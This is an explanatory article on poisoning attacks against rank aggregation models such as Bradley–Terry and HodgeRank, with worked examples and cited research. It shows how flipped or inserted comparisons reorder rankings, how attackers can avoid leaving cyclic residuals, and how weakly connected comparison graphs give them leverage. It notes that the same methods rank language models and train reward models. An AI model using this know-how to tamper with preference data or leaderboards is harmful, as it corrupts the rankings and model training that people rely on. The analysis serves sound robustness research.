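# Data Poisoning of Rank Aggregation and Bradley–Terry Ranking Models

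## How comparisons become a ranking, and what poisoning one means

Rank aggregation combines many comparisons or orderings, usually from many people, into a single ranking. Chess federations rank players from game results, and researchers have ranked wines, universities and typefaces similarly. The things ranked are called items, and the people or programs that judge them are called raters. Most of the data are pairwise comparisons, which are judgments that one item is better than another. This format suits human raters. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, cite an argument that most people can order only five to nine alternatives at a time, and add that comparing films two at a time is easier than rating twenty of them.

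Comparisons from different people contradict one another. If one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, no order satisfies all three, so every aggregation method is a rule for settling contradictions. The rule also determines which changes to the data affect the result. Sellers, election campaigns and the makers of competing products all have reasons to want such changes. Poisoning means changing the data used to fit a ranking or a model in order to change the result.

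The standard methods all start from a table of counts. Here $y_{ij}$ is the number of times item $i$ beat item $j$, $n_{ij}=y_{ij}+y_{ji}$ is the number of comparisons between them, and $W_i$ is the total number of wins for item $i$. An invented data set with four items and ten comparisons per pair is enough to show how each method works and fails.

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Wins over D | Total wins |
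|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 |
| B | 4 | – | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| C | 3 | 4 | – | 6 | 13 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | 9 |

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ernst Zermelo described this model in 1928 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it now carries their names. It gives each item a positive strength $\pi_i$, or equivalently a score $\theta_i=\log \pi_i$, and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

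$$p_{ij}=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

An item three times as strong as its opponent wins three comparisons in four. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so here we require the scores to sum to zero. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations of the formula, starting from anything from axioms about choice to the British playground game of conkers. That variety partly explains why the model is used in sport, psychology and the development of language models.

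Whoever fits the model looks for the scores that make the recorded results most probable. If the comparisons are independent, that probability (the likelihood) is

$$L(\theta)=\prod_{i<j}p_{ij}^{\,y_{ij}}\,p_{ji}^{\,y_{ji}}.$$

Taking logarithms and collecting the terms that contain each score gives

$$\log L(\theta)=\sum_i W_i\theta_i-\sum_{i<j}n_{ij}\log\left(e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}\right).$$

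At the maximum, the slope with respect to every $\theta_i$ is zero. The first sum contributes a slope of $W_i$ and the second takes away $\sum_j n_{ij}p_{ij}$, so the fitted scores satisfy

$$W_i=\sum_{j\neq i}n_{ij}\,p_{ij}\quad\text{for every item } i.$$

Each item's total observed wins equal the total the fitted model predicts against the opponents it met. In the four-item example, the fitted scores for A, B, C and D are about 0.65, 0.21, −0.21 and −0.65. With these scores, A is expected to win 6.09 times against B, 7.04 against C and 7.87 against D, which adds up to A's 21 observed wins.

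This condition depends only on each item's win total and the number of comparisons per pair, so statisticians call the win totals a sufficient statistic. Some tampering therefore has no effect. For example, if an attacker reverses one vote for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A, each item loses one win and gains another, and the Bradley–Terry scores don't change.

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, as in the table, the Bradley–Terry order is the order of the win totals. If $\theta_i>\theta_k$, then $i$ has a better chance than $k$ against every third item, and a better than even chance against $k$ itself. Its expected wins are therefore higher, and since expected and observed wins are equal, $W_i$ is higher than $W_k$. The Borda score, an item's total or average number of wins over the other items across raters, gives the same order. It is named after Jean-Charles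 de Borda, who proposed it as a voting method in 1781.

Bradley–Terry and Borda scores diverge when some pairs have many comparisons and others have none. Seven wins out of ten against strong opponents earn a higher Bradley–Terry score than seven out of ten against weak ones, but the same average Borda score. In *Rank Centrality*, Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) simulated 400 items with only some of the pairs compared. As the number of comparisons per pair grew, the error of the Borda ranking levelled off above zero, while the error of the Bradley–Terry fit kept shrinking.

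The fit can also give infinite scores. This happens when the items fall into two groups and one group won every comparison between them. Lester Ford published this condition in 1957, and Butler and Whelan (2000) build on it in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. In the example, deleting A's nine losses would send A's score to infinity. Analysts can prevent this by adding a small penalty on large scores.

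### Plackett–Luce: orderings of more than two items

Raters sometimes order several items at once. One rater's full ordering of $k$ items is a k-way label. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to such labels by treating the ordering as a series of choices: the rater picks the best of all $k$ items, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to strength. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, give the probability of an ordering that runs from $i_1$ down to $i_k$, in slightly different notation, as

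$$P(i_1\succ i_2\succ\dots\succ i_k)=\prod_{r=1}^{k}\frac{e^{\theta_{i_r}}}{\sum_{s=r}^{k}e^{\theta_{i_s}}}.$$

With $k=2$ this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With the four scores fitted above, the order A, B, C, D has probability 0.43 × 0.48 × 0.61, or about 0.13. That is about three times the 1 in 24 it would have if all orders were equally likely.

Under this model, the chance that $i$ stands above $j$ in a longer ordering is $p_{ij}$, whatever else is on the list. Analysts can therefore use rank breaking, which splits a k-way label into the pairwise comparisons it implies, and fit Bradley–Terry to the results. A four-way label gives six comparisons. Comparisons from one ordering are not independent, but Han and Xu show that the fitted scores still converge to the true ones under suitable conditions on the comparison data. Complete labels over the same items always give balanced data, because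 each label covers every pair exactly once, so the Bradley–Terry fit reproduces the Borda order. With rank breaking, one dishonest four-way label can reverse six comparisons.

### HodgeRank

HodgeRank, which Jiang and colleagues introduced, works with winning margins. For each compared pair, take the share of comparisons that $i$ won minus the share that $j$ won, $\bar y_{ij}=(y_{ij}-y_{ji})/n_{ij}$. The method then finds the scores whose differences come closest to those margins:

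$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{i<j}n_{ij}\left(s_i-s_j-\bar y_{ij}\right)^2.$$

This is weighted least squares, with heavily compared pairs counting for more. Setting the slopes to zero gives one linear equation per item,

$$\sum_{j}n_{ij}(s_i-s_j)=W_i-\text{losses}_i .$$

The coefficients on the left form a matrix known as the graph Laplacian. The graph is the comparison graph, which has a point for each item and an edge between each compared pair, weighted by the number of comparisons. Each diagonal entry holds an item's total number of comparisons, and each off-diagonal entry is $-n_{ij}$. Solving the system gives all the scores at once, and *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) points to algorithms that do so in nearly linear time. The matrix also determines how far one comparison can move a score, through a quantity called effective resistance.

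Because the example's data are balanced, the left side reduces to $40s_i$, so A scores (21 − 9)/40 = 0.3, B 0.1, C −0.1 and D −0.3. This is again the Borda order. Jiang and colleagues present their method as a generalisation of the Borda count to data with gaps.

The residual is the part of the margins that the scores cannot reproduce. It consists entirely of cycles, in which the margins from item to item and back to the start do not add up to zero. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the residual as a certificate of how far the ranking should be trusted. In the example the residual is zero, because the fitted differences match all six margins exactly. Real data rarely fit this exactly, and Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles may reflect people's real preferences rather than error.

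The method is still in use. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes it among methods for ranking language models, and *Voting with the Graph* (2025) tests it alongside Plackett–Luce and Rank Centrality for combining preferences from AI systems.

### Rank Centrality

Negahban and colleagues proposed a method that replaces the fitting of a likelihood with a random walk. Imagine a walker who stands on one item at a time and tends to move towards items that beat it. From item $i$ the walker moves to a compared item $j$ with probability

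$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{d_{\max}}\cdot\frac{y_{ji}}{n_{ij}},$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of opponents that any item has, and otherwise stays put. The score of an item is the share of time that the walker spends on it in the long run.

In the example, every item has three opponents. The walker moves from A to B with probability 0.4/3, to C with probability 0.3/3 and to D with probability 0.2/3, so it stays on A with probability 0.7. It leaves D, which loses to every other item, with probability 0.7.

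| Item | Total wins | Bradley–Terry score | HodgeRank score | Rank Centrality share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| B | 17 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| C | 13 | −0.21 | −0.1 | 0.18 |
| D | 9 | −0.65 | −0.3 | 0.11 |

The last column is very close to the Bradley–Terry strengths rescaled to sum to one (0.43, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12). This is because, if the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, the walker crosses from $i$ to $j$ as often as from $j$ to $i$ when its time on each item is proportional to that item's strength. With finite data the two methods give slightly different answers, though their errors were nearly the same in the simulations of Negahban and colleagues.

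In Rank Centrality, a win over an item that the walker visits often counts for more than a win over one it rarely visits. The method can misjudge items with few comparisons. When Negahban and colleagues ranked 83 drivers from the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, the plain version ranked two drivers first and second who had each entered a single race and finished it well. They suggest adding a small constant to every count to reduce this effect.

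### What an attacker can change, know and want

Someone who wants to fool an image classifier can leave its training data alone and doctor a picture that the finished system will see later. Specialists call this an evasion attack. Rank aggregation offers no such opening, as Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, explain. The analyst feeds in all the comparisons, reads off a ranking and stops. There is no test phase, and so no later input for an attacker to disguise. Short of breaking into the computer that does the fitting, all attacks on aggregation are attacks on its input. (Reward models, the neural networks that developers train on human preferences to score a language model's answers, do go on to receive new inputs, so for them poisoning is one danger among several.)

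Ma and colleagues let their attacker insert a comparison that no rater made, delete one that a rater did make, or flip the winner of a recorded comparison. A flip has the same effect as deleting the comparison and inserting one with the opposite winner. It leaves the number of comparisons per pair unchanged, so a check that only counts comparisons will not detect it.

The four items show the difference in cost. B trails A by four wins. Each flipped A–B vote takes a win from A and gives one to B, so two flips produce a tie and three put B first, by 20 wins to 18. An attacker who can only insert needs five new votes for B over A, and one who can only delete has to remove five of the six votes for A over B. (A and B still have equally many comparisons with C and D, so under Bradley–Terry and HodgeRank the item with more wins is still the one with the higher score.)

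Lifting D from last place to first takes more flips. Flipping six of the eight votes that A won against D and two of the seven that B won against D gives D 17 wins, A and B 15 each, and C 13. Seven flips cannot put D strictly first. They could raise D to 16 wins at most, so A and B would each have to drop to 15. That means removing eight wins from A and B combined, and each flip removes only one. Rank Centrality also puts D first after the eight flips, but it ranks B above A instead of tying them, because B still wins half of its votes against D while A wins only a fifth.

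An attack of this kind can leave traces. After the three A–B flips, A beats C by a wide margin and B beats C by a narrow one, yet B beats A comfortably, and about a fifth of the variation in the HodgeRank margins becomes cyclic residual. In this small example, an attacker can avoid these traces by making six flips instead of three, which is enough to swap the entire records of A and B and put B first with no residual.

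An attack also depends on what the attacker knows, which Ma and colleagues classify in two ways. Information is complete if the attacker can see and alter all the comparisons, and incomplete if the attacker can do so for only some of them. Feedback is perfect if the attacker learns the fitted scores, and imperfect if the attacker sees only the final order. Imperfect feedback protects less than it sounds, because the ranking algorithms are public and anyone who has the data can run them.

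Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack tries to make the whole ranking wrong without aiming for a particular new order, which would be enough for a rival platform that wants to spoil a shop's recommendations. A targeted attack aims for a chosen outcome, usually putting one item in first place. Ma and colleagues study targeted attacks.

Finally, the attacker's budget limits how much data they may change. Ma and colleagues set no budget, reasoning that an unrestricted attacker exposes a method's weaknesses most fully. That choice limits what we can conclude from their results about practical danger, since an attacker who can rewrite every comparison can produce any ranking. Other studies cap the total number of changes, and sometimes also the number of changes to any single pair.

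Budgets are hard to compare across studies because the units differ. In the example, three flips are 5 per cent of the sixty comparisons and eight are 13 per cent, but summing the changes in the counts $y_{ij}$ gives two units per flip. Counting corrupt raters instead of flips can also change which attack is smallest. Suppose that ten raters had each judged all six pairs once. The eight flips that put D first include six A–D votes, which must come from six different people. If three of the raters had each favoured A over B over C over D, those three alone could put D first with ten flips: nine to put D above everything on their ballots and one to put B above A. D would then have 18 wins and A 17.

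### Measuring the damage

For a targeted attack the obvious test is whether the chosen item came first. For an untargeted one, researchers need a measure of how far two rankings agree, and the usual choice is Kendall's tau. Go through every pair of items and check whether both rankings put the two in the same order. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ pairs disagree, then for $n$ items without ties

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

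Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. The Kendall distance counts the pairs that two rankings order differently. Papers sometimes call either one tau, so readers have to check whether a high number means agreement or disagreement.

In the example, the attack that puts B first reverses one of the six pairs and lowers tau to 0.67. The attack that puts D first gives the order D, A, B, C if the tie between A and B is broken in favor of A. This reverses three of the six pairs and lowers tau to 0.

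Tau gives every pair equal weight, regardless of where the pair sits in the ranking or how far apart the two items are. Negahban and colleagues preferred an error measure that weights each misplaced pair by the squared gap between the true scores, so confusing two close items adds little to the error. Equal weighting matters even more for attacks on first place, because swapping the top two items changes only one pair. In a ranking of 100 items, which has 4,950 pairs, that swap lowers tau from 1 to only 0.9996.

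## How far one comparison can move a score, and why the comparison graph matters

In the four-item example, each flipped vote between A and B closed half of the gap between them. The leverage of a comparison is how far a fitted score or score gap moves when that comparison changes. It depends on how many comparisons there are and which pairs they join. HodgeRank is the easiest place to start because its scores are a linear function of the votes, so the leverage of a flip can be calculated exactly.

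### Leverage in HodgeRank

In matrix form, the HodgeRank equations are $Ls=d$, where $L$ is the graph Laplacian, $s$ is the vector of scores, and $d_i$ is item $i$'s wins minus its losses. $L$ has no inverse because adding the same constant to every score leaves $Ls$ unchanged. Ma and colleagues therefore write the solution as $s=L^\dagger d$, where the pseudo-inverse $L^\dagger$ inverts $L$ among scores that sum to zero.

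Now suppose an attacker takes a vote that $b$ won against $a$ and flips it. Item $a$ gains a win and sheds a loss, so $d_a$ rises by 2, and $d_b$ falls by 2. The number of comparisons per pair stays the same, and so does $L$. With $e_a$ for the vector that has a 1 in position $a$ and zeros elsewhere, the scores change by

$$\Delta s = 2L^\dagger(e_a-e_b),$$

and the gap between $a$ and $b$ moves by

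$$2\,(e_a-e_b)^\top L^\dagger (e_a-e_b)=2R_{ab}.$$

$R_{ab}$ is the effective resistance between the two items. The name comes from an electrical analogy that Han, Luo and Xu (2026) describe in detail in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. Each compared pair becomes a resistor whose conductance is the number of comparisons, so 20 comparisons give a resistance of 1/20. If one unit of current enters at $a$ and leaves at $b$, the voltages solve $Lv=e_a-e_b$, and the voltage difference between $a$ and $b$ is $R_{ab}$. A flip acts like two units of current, and the changes in the scores are the voltages it produces.

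Resistors in series add their resistances, and resistors in parallel add their conductances. Two items therefore have a low effective resistance if many short routes join them. A flipped vote between such items changes their score gap less, because it is weighed against the indirect evidence from the other routes. Han and colleagues also recall that no two points in such a network differ in voltage by more than the two terminals do, so a flipped vote never changes any other score gap by more than it changes the gap between the two items compared.

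Inserting a vote changes $L$ as well as $d$. If $g$ is the current gap $s_a-s_b$, one new vote for $a$ over $b$ raises that gap by

$$\frac{R_{ab}\,(1-g)}{1+R_{ab}}.$$

A vote for the underdog moves the scores more than a vote for the favourite, because the current scores give it a lower probability. In the four-item data, adding a vote for B over A moves their gap by 0.057, while flipping an existing vote between them moves it by 0.1.

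### Sixty comparisons on two graphs

The sixty comparisons in the four-item example could form a chain A–B–C–D, with twenty for each neighbouring pair and none for the other pairs, instead of covering all six pairs evenly.

On the chain, only one route joins A and B, so their effective resistance is 1/20, or 0.05. On the complete graph, A and B have a direct link of conductance 10 and two detours, through C and through D, of conductance 5 each. The C–D link carries no current because C and D are at the same voltage. The total conductance is therefore 20, and the effective resistance is again 0.05. Flipping one comparison moves the gap between the two items compared by 0.1 on either graph, but its effect on the gap between the two ends of the chain differs between the graphs.

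| Flipped vote | A–D gap moves by, on the chain | A–D gap moves by, on the complete graph |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B–C | 0.1 | 0 |
| C–D | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| A–C or B–D | no such votes | 0.05 |
| A–D | no such votes | 0.1 |

On the chain A–B–C–D, the gap between A and D can be estimated only through all three links, so a rater who compares only B and C can move that gap as far as any other rater can. Flipping a B–C comparison in B's favor raises the scores of A and B together and lowers those of C and D together. On the complete graph, the same flip moves only the scores of B and C.

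Suppose that on the chain each item won 12 of its 20 comparisons with the next one down. HodgeRank then gives the same scores as in the complete-graph example: 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Lifting D to first place takes seven flips on the chain, compared with eight on the complete graph, and the attacker can make all seven on C–D without changing any vote that involves A or B. The attacker saves only one flip. The bigger problem is detection, because a chain has no cycles and the HodgeRank residual therefore stays at zero whatever the attacker does.

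### The Bradley–Terry version

Bradley–Terry scores are not linear in the votes, but a small change can be treated as if they were. If the scores shift slightly, the probability $p_{ij}$ shifts by about $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})(\Delta\theta_i-\Delta\theta_j)$, and for expected wins to keep matching observed wins the new scores must satisfy

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,(\Delta\theta_i-\Delta\theta_j)\approx\Delta W_i .$$

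This is another Laplacian system, in which each edge has weight $n_{ij}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ instead of $n_{ij}$. Chen (2023) derives the same matrix, as the curvature of the log-likelihood, in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*. A flip adds one win to $a$ and takes one from $b$, so the gap moves by roughly the effective resistance computed with these weights. In the complete four-item example, that resistance between A and B is about 0.23 and the fitted gap is 0.44, which agrees with the earlier count of two flips to a tie.

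The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.0475 for a pair that one side wins 95 per cent of the time. Twenty comparisons that split 19–1 therefore constrain a score gap about as tightly as four comparisons between equals. If a strong item has met only one opponent and beaten it 19 times in 20, Bradley–Terry puts it log 19, or 2.94, above that opponent. Flipping one of those wins to a loss makes the record 18–2 and the gap 2.20, so the item drops by 0.75 relative to every other item in the data. If the record had been 10–10, one flip would have moved the item by 0.20. Under HodgeRank, it would have moved by 0.1 in both cases.

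A lopsided pair is not easy to reverse despite its high leverage, since the weaker side takes the lead, at 11–9, only after ten flips. The strong item's position is at risk among rivals of similar strength that it never met. Through a similar effect, the attacker needs one fewer flip on the chain under Bradley–Terry than under HodgeRank. Six flips on C–D leave A and D tied under HodgeRank but put D first under Bradley–Terry, because the flips make that pair more lopsided and each further one moves the gap more than the last.

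### Foster's theorem: a fixed average

The chain and the complete graph gave the same leverage on the flipped pair's own gap, and this is an instance of a general law. *Spectral Sparsification via Bounded-Independence Sampling* (2020) states it for any connected weighted graph with $n$ points and credits it to a 1949 paper by Foster. In the notation used here,

$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}R_{ij}=n-1 .$$

The sum is 3 × 20 × 0.05 = 3 on the chain and 6 × 10 × 0.05 = 3 on the complete graph.

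HodgeRank replaces the observed margins with the nearest margins that some set of scores could produce, which is a projection. A pair's own observed margin has weight $n_{ij}R_{ij}$ in its fitted gap. These weights sum to the trace of the projection, and *Effective Resistance in Simplicial Complexes* (2025) points out that the trace of an orthogonal projection equals its rank. The rank here is $n-1$, the number of scores that are free to vary once their sum is fixed.

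With $N$ comparisons in all, the average of $R_{ij}$ over comparisons is therefore $(n-1)/N$, and a flip moves its own pair's gap by $2(n-1)/N$ on average. Rearranging the comparisons doesn't change these averages, so an organiser can lower them only by collecting more comparisons per item. The shape of the graph determines how the leverage is spread among the comparisons. It also determines how much a flip changes the gaps between items that nobody compared, which the theorem doesn't cover.

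Devriendt and Lambiotte (2022), in *Discrete curvature on graphs from the effective resistance*, give the range of the product $n_{ij}R_{ij}$ as 0 to 1. It reaches 1 only if removing the link would split the graph in two. The product also equals the probability that a random spanning tree contains that link. A spanning tree is a set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ items, and the draw favours heavier links. In the complete four-item graph, every link has a product of 0.5, so a change in a pair's observed margin moves its fitted gap by only half as much, because the other comparisons also constrain the gap. On the chain, every product is 1, so each linked pair's fitted gap matches its observed margin.

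### Bridges

A link whose removal splits the graph is a bridge. No other path connects its two items, so its resistance is $1/n_{ab}$, and flipping one comparison between them shifts the gap in their scores by $2/n_{ab}$. The gap between any item on one side of the bridge and any item on the other shifts by the same amount, because the scores on each side move together.

Suppose there are ten items in two groups of five. Each pair inside a group is compared 20 times, and a single pair, compared twice, joins the groups, which makes 402 comparisons in total. Inside a group, the effective resistance between two items is 0.02, and flipping the result of one comparison moves that pair's score gap by 0.04. For the pair that joins the groups, the resistance is 0.5, and one flip moves all 25 gaps between the groups by 1, which is half the range of a HodgeRank margin (−1 to 1). If one group won both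 of the joining comparisons, and scores within each group differ by less than 0.5, flipping both results puts every item of the lower group above every item of the upper one. The attacker has then changed 0.5 per cent of the data, and Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings is −0.11.

Bradley–Terry is more sensitive. If the two votes linking the groups are split 1–1, flipping one gives one group every win between the groups, and the fitted gap between their scores becomes infinite unless the fit includes a penalty.

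Two groups joined by only a few comparisons behave much the same way. If 50 comparisons joined them, spread evenly over the 25 cross-group pairs, flipping one would move the gap between the group averages by 0.04, about as much as flipping a comparison inside a group moves the gap between the two items compared. The usual measure of such bottlenecks is algebraic connectivity, $\lambda_2$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$. It is zero if the graph is disconnected. However the items are divided into two sets, $\lambda_2$ is at most $n$ times the number of comparisons between the sets, divided by the product of the set sizes. With the bridge compared twice, $\lambda_2$ is therefore at most 10 × 2 / 25 = 0.8. Spreading the same 402 comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs would raise it to about 89.

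Han and colleagues show that no effective resistance exceeds $2/\lambda_2$, so flipping one comparison in HodgeRank can't move any gap by more than $4/\lambda_2$. This guarantee is useful when $\lambda_2$ is large, but a low value doesn't necessarily mean the whole ranking is vulnerable, since one item with few comparisons can lower $\lambda_2$ even when the rest are well connected. For large, well-connected graphs in which no pair meets more than once, Han and colleagues find that the resistance between two items is close to $1/d_i+1/d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of comparisons item $i$ has had. The most vulnerable items on such a graph are therefore those with few comparisons, such as new entries on a leaderboard.

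### Random error follows the same graph

Statisticians arrived at these quantities by asking how far fitted scores are likely to stray from the true ones when every vote is honest but noisy. *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs* (Osting, Brune and Osher, 2012) shows that the covariance of HodgeRank scores is proportional to $L^\dagger$, so the variance of the fitted gap between two items is proportional to the effective resistance between them. With nearly even votes, the standard error of the A–D gap is about 0.39 on the chain and 0.22 on the complete graph.

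Comparable results hold for Bradley–Terry. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, applied least squares to the logarithms of the win ratios and proved that, with many comparisons per pair, the relative error scales with the square root of the graph's resistance. They also proved that no method can do much better. Chen showed that, given enough data, the error of the maximum-likelihood fit for each pair of items scales with the square root of the resistance between them. Earlier bounds had mostly used $\lambda_2$. One of these, from *$\ell_{\infty}$-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo, 2021), limits the error of the worst-estimated item by a quantity that grows as $\lambda_2$ falls, and grows exponentially with the largest true score gap among the compared pairs. The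 score gap matters because, again, lopsided pairs constrain the scores only weakly. The 2026 bound of Han and colleagues has one term for the resistance between the two items and another for $\lambda_2$, and it does not assume that items have similar numbers of comparisons.

A comparison graph can give accurate estimates without including every pair. Chen studied items arranged along a line, where raters compare only items within a certain distance of each other. Once that distance reaches roughly the square root of the number of items, the score gap between the two ends is nearly as easy to estimate as the gap between neighbours. An organiser who matches only similar items can therefore avoid the weakness of the chain by also comparing each item with somewhat more distant ones.

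Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compared graphs with the same total number of comparisons, $N$. They measured the squared error summed over all items, in the worst case over true scores within a fixed range. The last column below is an addition showing which links are bridges.

| Comparison graph | Squared error grows as | Links that are bridges |
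|---|---|---|
| Complete | $n^2/N$, the best possible | none |
| Star (one hub compared with every other item) | $n^2/N$, the best possible | all |
| Chain | between $n^3/N$ and $n^4/N$ | all |
| Cycle | between $n^3/N$ and $n^4/N$ | none |
| Barbell (two complete groups, one link) | between $n^3/N$ and $n^4/N$ | the joining link |

In their simulations too, the complete graph and the star had the lowest errors and the chain and the barbell the highest.

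### Where noise and an adversary part

These theorems don't cover attacks, because they assume independent votes drawn from the model, and their bounds hold with high probability over that randomness. An attacker's votes are neither independent nor random. The algebra still applies, though, because the matrix that maps noise in the votes to error in the scores also determines how far flipped votes shift the scores.

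The star graph, in which every other item is compared only with a hub, handles noise as well as the complete graph, up to a constant factor, but is more vulnerable to tampering. With sixty comparisons on four items, a flip between the hub and another item moves that item by 0.1 relative to all the rest. On the complete graph, a flip moves an item by 0.1 relative to one opponent and by 0.05 relative to the others. An attacker who wants to raise one item against all the others therefore gains up to twice as much from each flip on the star. The star also has no cycles, so tampering leaves no residual that a cycle check could detect.

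Sample size also affects honest errors and attacks differently. Honest errors point in both directions and partly cancel, so the standard error of a gap shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. An attacker's flips all point the same way and add up. On the complete four-item graph, three A–B flips out of sixty votes move the gap by 0.3, or 1.3 standard errors. With ten times as many votes on every pair, three flips move it by only 0.03. But an attacker who still controls 5 per cent of the votes now has thirty flips, which again move the gap by 0.3, and this is now 4.2 standard errors because the standard error is smaller. More data of the same kind protects against noise and a fixed number of flips, but not against a fixed share, so guarantees of recovery under corruption need their own assumptions.

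The same division appears in research on choosing which pairs to compare. Osting and colleagues look for the graph with the largest $\lambda_2$. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they add one comparison at a time. At each step they compute the eigenvector for $\lambda_2$, which gives every item a number. These numbers tend to separate the two sides of the worst bottleneck, and they compare the two items whose numbers are furthest apart.

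They tried this on 2,367 films from a Yahoo data set, where users' ratings implied 8.3 million pairwise comparisons. $\lambda_2$ was only 154, while the upper limit for that many comparisons was about 7,035. Adding 832 chosen comparisons, 0.01 per cent of the total, raised it to 333. Adding 832 random ones made no visible difference. Most of the chosen comparisons joined two parts of the graph that had few links between them.

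American college football has a similar bottleneck because teams play mainly within their own conferences. For the 246 teams and 1,430 games of the 2011–12 season, $\lambda_2$ was 0.70. Random schedules of the same size averaged 2.89, and a schedule built by the step-by-step method reached 6.63. In a simulation on the 119 teams of the upper subdivision, the fitted ranking disagreed with the true one on 35 per cent of pairs. Doubling the games lowered this to 30 per cent with random new games and to 27 per cent with new games selected using the step-by-step method.

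These gains assume that the added comparisons are honest. In HodgeRank, both $L$ and the eigenvector depend only on how often each pair met, so an attacker can find the weak places in the graph without seeing any results. In the ten-item example, if the two bridging votes were split 1–1, one inserted vote on that pair would move every gap between the groups by a third of a point. A vote between two equally scored items in the same group would move their gap by only 0.02. An organiser trying to reduce noise would ask for comparisons across the bridge first, but those are also where a dishonest answer does the most damage.

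## Attacks that scramble a whole ranking

An attacker can use effective resistance to find the single flip that moves a given score gap furthest. Scrambling a whole ranking takes many changes, and their effects interact because the ranker refits every score to the changed data. An untargeted attack is therefore a two-level optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses the data and the ranker then fits the scores to them.

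### The two-level problem

Let $y$ be the table of clean counts and $\tilde y$ the table that the attacker hands over. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ E\big(\hat\theta(\tilde y),\hat\theta(y)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta(\tilde y)=\arg\min_\theta\ \ell(\theta;\tilde y).$$

Here $E$ measures ranking error, for example one minus Kendall's tau. The ranker's loss $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood for Bradley–Terry and the weighted squared error for HodgeRank. The attacker's budget limits how far $\tilde y$ can differ from $y$.

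Counts are whole numbers, so the attacker can't improve an attack by small continuous adjustments. There are more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 votes to flip out of 10,000, though many of them are equivalent, and integer problems of this kind are NP-hard in general. Kendall's tau is also hard to optimize because it stays constant until two scores cross and then jumps. The refit adds products of unknowns. In HodgeRank, the condition $L(\tilde y)\,s=d(\tilde y)$ multiplies counts that the attacker chooses by scores that depend on those counts.

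Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, study a close relative of the Bradley–Terry case. Bradley–Terry is a logistic regression in which each comparison enters as +1 for one item and −1 for the other. Their attacker adds a fixed number of invented observations to maximise the loss on the clean data, and the victim refits on the combined data with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty guarantees a unique best fit, so they can replace the victim's fitting problem with the condition that the slope of the penalised loss is zero. Their invented observations can vary continuously, which avoids the whole-number problem, but they still found it hard to prove that an attack was the worst possible. They also describe earlier work on a related regression attack with yes/no variables, in which researchers could prove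 optimality only for toy examples.

The attacker can avoid the whole-number difficulty by working with shares of the vote instead of counts. Let $p_{ij}=y_{ij}/M$ be the share of all $M$ votes that favour $i$ over $j$. The attacker chooses new shares $q_{ij}$, which can be any non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the budget limits the distance between $p$ and $q$. HodgeRank gives the same scores for shares as for counts, because multiplying every count by the same factor leaves its scores unchanged. The attacker solves this smooth problem, then multiplies the resulting shares by the number of votes and rounds.

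### The dynamic attack

The research group around Ke Ma and Qianqian Xu took this approach in 2021, with two attacks they named dynamic and static. They attacked a method that ranks by least squares, as HodgeRank does, so they didn't directly test the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

Under least squares, a vote for $i$ over $j$ has squared error $r_{ij}^2=(1-\theta_i+\theta_j)^2$, which is large when the vote contradicts the scores. The dynamic attacker knows the fitted scores and solves

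$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{i\neq j}q_{ij}\,(1-\hat\theta_i+\hat\theta_j)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac12\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{(q_{ij}-p_{ij})^2}{p_{ij}}\le\alpha,\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ell(\theta;p).$$

The middle condition keeps $q$ within chi-squared divergence $\alpha$ of the clean distribution, a region called a chi-squared ball. In the four-item example, a vote for D over A has squared error 2.56 and a vote for A over D has 0.16, so the attacker moves weight from A-over-D votes to D-over-A votes.

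That is a sensible direction, but the lower level uses the clean shares $p$, not the poisoned shares $q$. The scores $\hat\theta$ are therefore fixed before the attacker starts, and the objective omits the ranker's response to the poison. Flipping a vote across a score gap $g$ raises the sum of squared errors by $4g$, regardless of the vote's leverage. In the earlier example of two groups joined by a bridge, a flip on the bridge moved its gap 25 times as far as a flip inside a group, yet both flips add the same amount to this objective if the two gaps are equal.

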